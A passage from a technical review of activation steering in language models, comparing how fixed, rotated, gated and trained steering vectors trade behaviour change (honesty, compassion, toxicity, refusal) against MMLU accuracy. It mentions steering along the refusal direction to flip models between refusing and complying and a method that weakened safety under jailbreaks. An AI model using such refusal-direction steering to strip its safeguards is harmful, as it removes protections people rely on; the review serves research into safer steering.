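Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%. The preference log-odds are 1.10 and the utility log-odds are −0.41. If steering changes the probabilities to 18% and 2%, the preference log-odds rise to 2.20 and the utility log-odds fall to −1.39.

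Utility here is the probability that the model gives one of these two answers, so it falls when the model writes a third, equally good answer. If the two answers were the letters of a two-option test, utility would be their combined probability. It would fall when the output became unusable, but it wouldn't depend on which letter was right.

Xu and colleagues then assume that each activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which describes how well the later layers can process it. Average validity depends on the steering coefficient m:

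D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the coefficient at which the steered activation comes closest to the typical region, L sets the width of the safe range, and p sets how fast validity falls outside it. All three can differ between positive and negative coefficients. With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at a coefficient of 1, 0.5 at 2, 0.2 at 4 and 0.04 at 10.

The two log-odds then follow

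- preference log-odds = (αm + β) · D(m) + b
- utility log-odds = β′ · D(m) + b′

Steering raises preference directly through αm and weakens both preference and utility through D(m). The utility formula has no αm term because Xu and colleagues assume the steering vector is at right angles to the direction that carries utility.

The researchers fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three datasets, covering psychopathic traits, power-seeking and a mixture of ten concepts. For steering vectors, R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) was 0.93 to 0.99 for the preference curves and 0.97 to 0.99 for the utility curves. The formulas fitted about as well when the researchers changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

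### What the good fit leaves open

The fit is weak evidence for a typical region, because Xu and colleagues assume the region and never measure an activation's distance from it. Their formulas also have eight adjustable parameters for the utility curve and nine for the preference curve, enough to match almost any smooth curve that peaks near zero, falls and levels off.

Normalisation alone can produce the same formula. In the earlier calculation, it multiplied the question's contribution to the logits by 1/√(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the rest of the stream. Since ρ is proportional to the coefficient, this factor equals D(m) with m₀ = 0 and p = ½. The two lengths are equal when the coefficient is √L. Normalisation also multiplies the steering vector's contribution by this factor, which gives the term αm · D(m). The preference between two one-token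 answers would therefore follow the formula even in a model with no later layers that an unusual activation could disturb.

The fitted value of p could help distinguish between the two explanations. A value near ½ would suggest that normalisation is enough to explain the loss, while a much larger one would mean that something else also contributes.

The theory also predicts a decline, but not that the decline ends at chance. At large coefficients, D(m) approaches zero and the utility log-odds level off at b′, which the researchers fit to the data. If the formula were applied to the probability of the right letter on MMLU, that probability would level off at 25% only if b′ were −1.10, and the theory doesn't require that value. An activation outside the typical region could lead to equal probabilities for all the letters, to the same letter every time, or to no letter at all.

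Herbster and colleagues come closer to measuring the region by recording how far steering moved activations along the steering direction, in standard deviations of their usual spread. On Qwen3.6 27B, adding the same vector to every token moved activations by up to about 50 standard deviations for honesty and 100 for compassion, far outside the range that ordinary text produces. Two methods that steer more selectively moved them by close to zero for compassion and at most about 15 standard deviations for honesty, and they did less damage.

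This fits the idea of a typical region, but a long vector moves an activation far by any measure, so the result doesn't show whether the loss comes from the activation being unusual or from the change being large. A better test would compare changes of equal length. The difference between two real prompts' activations can be long, but adding it to the first activation gives the second, which is typical by definition. If the model stayed coherent after that change but not after a random one of the same length, leaving the region would matter apart from the length of the change.

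### Turning activations without lengthening them

The method in *Angular Steering* changes an activation's direction but not its length. It works in a fixed plane whose first axis, b₁, is the refusal direction, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The other axis, b₂, captures how that direction varies from layer to layer. If h_P is the part of an activation h that lies in the plane, the method turns it to a chosen angle θ and leaves the rest alone:

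h′ = h − h_P + |h_P| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, let h be (3, 4, 12) and let the plane be the first two coordinates. The part of h in the plane has length 5. Setting its angle to 0° gives (5, 0, 12), and setting it to 180° gives (−5, 0, 12). The total length is 13 at every angle.

The method can't change an activation by more than twice the length of the part in the plane, which is 10 in this example. If the plane held a tenth of an activation's length, the strongest rotation would have a relative norm of only 0.2, so no setting corresponds to a very large steering coefficient. The method also rotates only the normalised copies that the attention and feed-forward modules take as input, so it never adds a vector to the residual stream itself.

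*Angular Steering* tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at 10° intervals around the circle, using shortened versions of MMLU and five other benchmarks. Scores mostly stayed close to those of the unsteered models, except for Qwen 2.5 3B, whose scores dropped between 160° and 280°. Each shortened benchmark has only 100 questions, so a single score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and small losses would be hard to see.

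The bigger problem with reading these scores as evidence that rotation is harmless is that the researchers used an adaptive version of the method, which rotates an activation only if it already points toward refusal. Activations from harmless prompts tend to point the other way, so the method probably left many of the activations for each exam question unchanged. When the researchers rotated every activation, the models with at least seven billion parameters still wrote coherent text, but the two with three billion often didn't.

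Another of their experiments shows that keeping the activation's length fixed isn't enough to avoid the loss. It rotated each activation in a plane containing that activation and the refusal direction. Rotating to 0° in that plane replaces the activation with the refusal direction at the original length, so no information about the question remains. Benchmark scores dropped significantly at most angles and recovered only near 90°, where the method removes the refusal component and keeps the rest. On Gemma 2 9B, the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text reached 35, compared with at most 2.3 for the fixed plane.

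This agrees with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that the extra length causes little of the harm. Rotation in a fixed plane seems to protect accuracy by limiting how much of the activation it can replace, but this limit may also weaken the steering effect. In the paper's direct comparison, rotation and addition elicited equally many harmful answers. Both were applied in the plane that damages benchmark accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much control is lost in the safer plane.

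### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, each applied at a single layer. For honesty, they trained a classifier on activations from honest and dishonest answers. This gave them a steering direction and a boundary between the two sides. The methods differ in how they change a token's projection, which is its position along that direction:

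- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient adds the same vector to every token. At a coefficient of 1, the vector is as long as the gap between the average dishonest and honest projections.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection leaves tokens on the honest side alone and moves all others to a single target. The coefficient sets how many standard deviations the target lies beyond the honest average.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection also leaves the honest side alone. It moves each other token by twice its distance to the boundary times the coefficient, so a coefficient of 1 reflects the token across the boundary.

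The table takes the coefficients the researchers chose for honesty and applies them to a made-up example. In this example, the dishonest average is −2, the honest average is 2, the boundary is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Token's projection before steering | Fixed, coefficient 4 | Target, coefficient 36 | Mirror, coefficient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (clearly dishonest) | 14 | 20 | 14 |
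| −0.1 (just short of the boundary) | 15.9 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 1 (on the honest side) | 17 | 1 | 1 |

The target method moves a nearly neutral token even more than the fixed method does, while the mirror method barely moves it. This difference matters for MMLU because Llama's activations on neutral text, such as exam questions, lie near or below the honesty boundary.

To measure the steered behaviour, the researchers instructed the model to be dishonest or dismissive and had another model rate its answers from 0 to 100. Without steering, the answers scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion. The unsteered model's MMLU accuracy was 82.2%.

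| Method | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The mirror method lost the least accuracy, but it also changed the behaviour the least. It raised honesty by 38 points, compared with 51 for the fixed method. If the fixed method's honesty gain were proportional to its steering coefficient, and its accuracy loss to the square of that coefficient, weakening it to a gain of 38 points would reduce its loss from 13 points to about 7. The mirror method lost only 3.3 points, so weaker steering probably explains only part of its advantage.

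The rest probably comes from the mirror method steering some inputs more than others. The researchers measured behaviour under instructions that push many tokens far onto the dishonest side. Exam questions seem to lie closer to the boundary, where the method moves tokens only a little. Its high MMLU score therefore mostly shows that it barely changed the exam questions, not that the model could still answer them under strong steering. This is still a benefit for a deployed model, because most users' questions need no correction.

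The mirror method kept its MMLU accuracy over the full range of coefficients, up to 4, while the fixed method's accuracy fell below 25% under compassion steering. But raising the coefficient doesn't make the mirror method change the activations much more. On their behaviour tests, Herbster and colleagues found that the length of the change grew with the coefficient for the fixed method and stayed fairly constant for the other two methods.

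The target method's 16-point loss seems to depend on where Llama's boundary lies. On Qwen3.6 27B, the same method lost about 0.6 points under honesty steering and 2.5 under compassion steering. The fixed method still collapsed at higher coefficients.

Herbster and colleagues tested steering that does act during the task, using Among Us, a game of deception. They steered only the two players whose role requires lying. These players' win rate fell from 51% to 20% with the mirror method and to 5% with the target method. The researchers attribute the drop to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces ability. That claim is doubtful for the target method, which lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the extra losses may come from worse play.

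### Scaling the steering for each token

A boundary treats tokens just on either side of it differently, however similar they are. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gradual gate instead. At each steered layer, a small classifier estimates how much a token's activation resembles unwanted text. It learns this from 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences and gives a gate value g between 0 and 1. The method then mixes the original activation t with its steered version T(t):

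t′ = (1 − g) · t + g · T(t)

If T adds twice the steering vector, a token with a gate value of 0.9 receives 1.8 times the vector, and one with a gate value of 0.02 receives 0.04 times the vector.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary steering with a difference of means reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2% and MMLU accuracy from 74.2% to 73.1%. With the gate, steering reduced toxicity further, to 9.8%, while accuracy was almost the same, at 73.0%.

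The researchers chose each method's strength so that MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3%, so a collapse could not appear in these scores. In the same comparison, CAST, an earlier method that switches steering fully on or off depending on the input, reduced toxicity to 11.1% and left MMLU accuracy at 74.3%. On this model, CAST preserved accuracy better than the gradual gate but removed less toxicity.

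Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also varied the strength from 0 to 10. At any given level of toxicity, the gated versions had higher MMLU accuracy than the ungated ones, but accuracy still declined as the strength rose. Gating therefore moves the collapse to a higher strength without preventing it. One likely reason is that the value of this kind of gate never reaches zero. If the value is 0.05 for an exam question, a strength of 10 still adds half of the original vector to every token.

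In one of their examples, they steered a model away from bananas at a strength of 2 and asked it to continue two texts. The model continued a story about an old man sensibly, but when a text about a monkey eating bananas opened the gate, its continuation began "numbers He lives in the file", followed by more nonsense. Two other steering methods with the same kind of gate produced more readable text about cheese and fruit, so this single example doesn't show how often such failures occur. Still, it illustrates why researchers need to test ability on inputs that activate the steering. Both of the paper's main measures of ability, MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia, use text that mostly doesn't activate it.

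### Choosing a less harmful vector

A different approach keeps the addition and changes the vector. Xu and colleagues propose SPLIT, which trains the vector on the pairs of matched answers described earlier. With ℓ₊ = −log P₊ and ℓ₋ = −log P₋, training minimises

λ₊ℓ₊ + λ₋ℓ₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊))

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term rewards a preference for the wanted answer until the preference log-odds reach θ, after which nothing in the training rewards stronger steering.

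On AxBench, a set of prompts for steering toward specific concepts, the researchers combined ratings for the concept, following instructions and fluency into one score from 0 to 2. SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 on both Gemma and Qwen, while simple differences of means scored 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen. RePS, an earlier method that also trains the vector, scored 1.56 on Gemma and 1.64 on Qwen, so SPLIT's advantage on Qwen is negligible. The test also has only 80 prompts.

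SPLIT wasn't evaluated on MMLU, and there is reason to doubt that its gains would carry over. Its utility terms keep the answers to the training prompts likely, which may not protect answers to questions about law or medicine. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé compared five methods for making models refuse fewer harmless requests. One method, much like part of SPLIT's objective, trains a vector to make good answers more likely. It lowered a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%, while a simple difference of means lowered it by only 3 points. SPLIT's additional terms might prevent such a loss, but confirming that would require an MMLU sweep.

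Steering can have serious side effects even when MMLU accuracy barely changes. Another method in the same comparison first removes from the steering vector any overlap with the direction for refusing truly harmful requests. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, this method lowered MMLU accuracy by 1 point. But when Goyal and Daumé combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the share of safe responses fell from 55% to 30%. MMLU tests abilities largely unrelated to the steered behaviour, so it may miss damage to closely related ones.

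A better vector might also work at lower strength. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) build vectors from examples in the model's fine-tuning data. They prove that such a vector points along the shortest path across the boundary between refusing and complying, assuming that activations form an ellipsoidal cloud and that the boundary is at right angles to one of the cloud's axes. A shorter push should reduce accuracy less under either explanation of the loss.

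Their experiments support the method only in part. They scored each vector by the share of responses it could flip between refusal and compliance at any tested strength. On Tülu 3 8B, a model whose training data is public, the best vector from that data scored 99%, and one from an outside dataset scored only 73%. But a vector from another outside dataset scored 98%, higher than the vectors from two of the three training datasets. The ranking was also similar for a Llama model that, as far as anyone knows, was not trained on any of this data. The quality of the examples may therefore matter more than whether the model was trained on them. A more efficient vector avoids the loss by making large coefficients unnecessary, but large coefficients could still cause it.

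### Is some cost unavoidable?

The strongest argument that the loss is unavoidable comes from normalisation. The more of the normalised residual stream the steering direction takes up, the less is left for information about the question. This applies to rotation as much as to addition, because normalisation keeps only the direction of the result.

A better vector or training objective might delay the loss, but once the steering direction makes up nearly all of the model's activations, they contain almost no information about the question. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this limit for steering by addition.

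Some behaviours also conflict by definition with answering correctly. A model that refuses every request can't answer an exam question, and one that states falsehoods on every topic will get many questions wrong. No steering method could avoid this loss of accuracy, although it would appear as refusals or systematic errors and not necessarily as a score near 25%.

The opposing argument is that most behaviours need only a vector that is small relative to the stream. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, moving from the average neutral activation to the average fearful one took a vector with a relative norm of about 0.14. A vector of that size at right angles to the stream would leave the question with 99% of its usual contribution. If a behaviour needs a vector no larger than that, a loss of 10 or 20 points is a sign of a poor method.

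Prompting can produce a strong behaviour in a model that still works normally. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence when instructed to be honest. The three steering methods, which had to overcome an instruction to be dishonest, scored 62 to 77 for honesty and 87 to 89 for coherence. The model can therefore be both honest and coherent, so at least some of the loss must come from how steering produces the behaviour.

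Comparisons between methods also suggest that a large loss can be avoided. On Qwen3.6 27B, the mirror method raised the compassion score from 20 to 78 and lost at most about 2.5 points on MMLU, while the fixed method raised the compassion score only to 71. The earlier results from *FishBack* show that the direction of the vector matters as well.

The two arguments mostly concern different steering strengths. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the steering vector dominates the residual stream, regardless of its direction or the method used to add it. At the strengths that most behaviours seem to need, much of the loss reported for simply adding a vector looks avoidable, either by choosing a better vector or by not steering unrelated text.

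It is less clear whether any method can steer strongly on a difficult question and still let the model answer it correctly. This matters because the inputs that need correction may also be difficult. For example, a user may ask for a medical diagnosis from a model that tends to deceive, and the answer has to be both honest and correct. The selective methods would then steer at full strength on the tokens that the model needs for its answer.

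Researchers could test this by forcing every gate open on MMLU questions, so that each method changes every token. They would need to compare the methods at strengths that affect behaviour equally, and report the relative norm of the change each one makes. If the model stayed accurate under rotation or a SPLIT vector at a relative norm where simple addition reduces accuracy to 25%, the collapse would be specific to simple addition. If accuracy collapsed at about the same relative norm under all the methods, the limited length of the normalised stream would be the better explanation.
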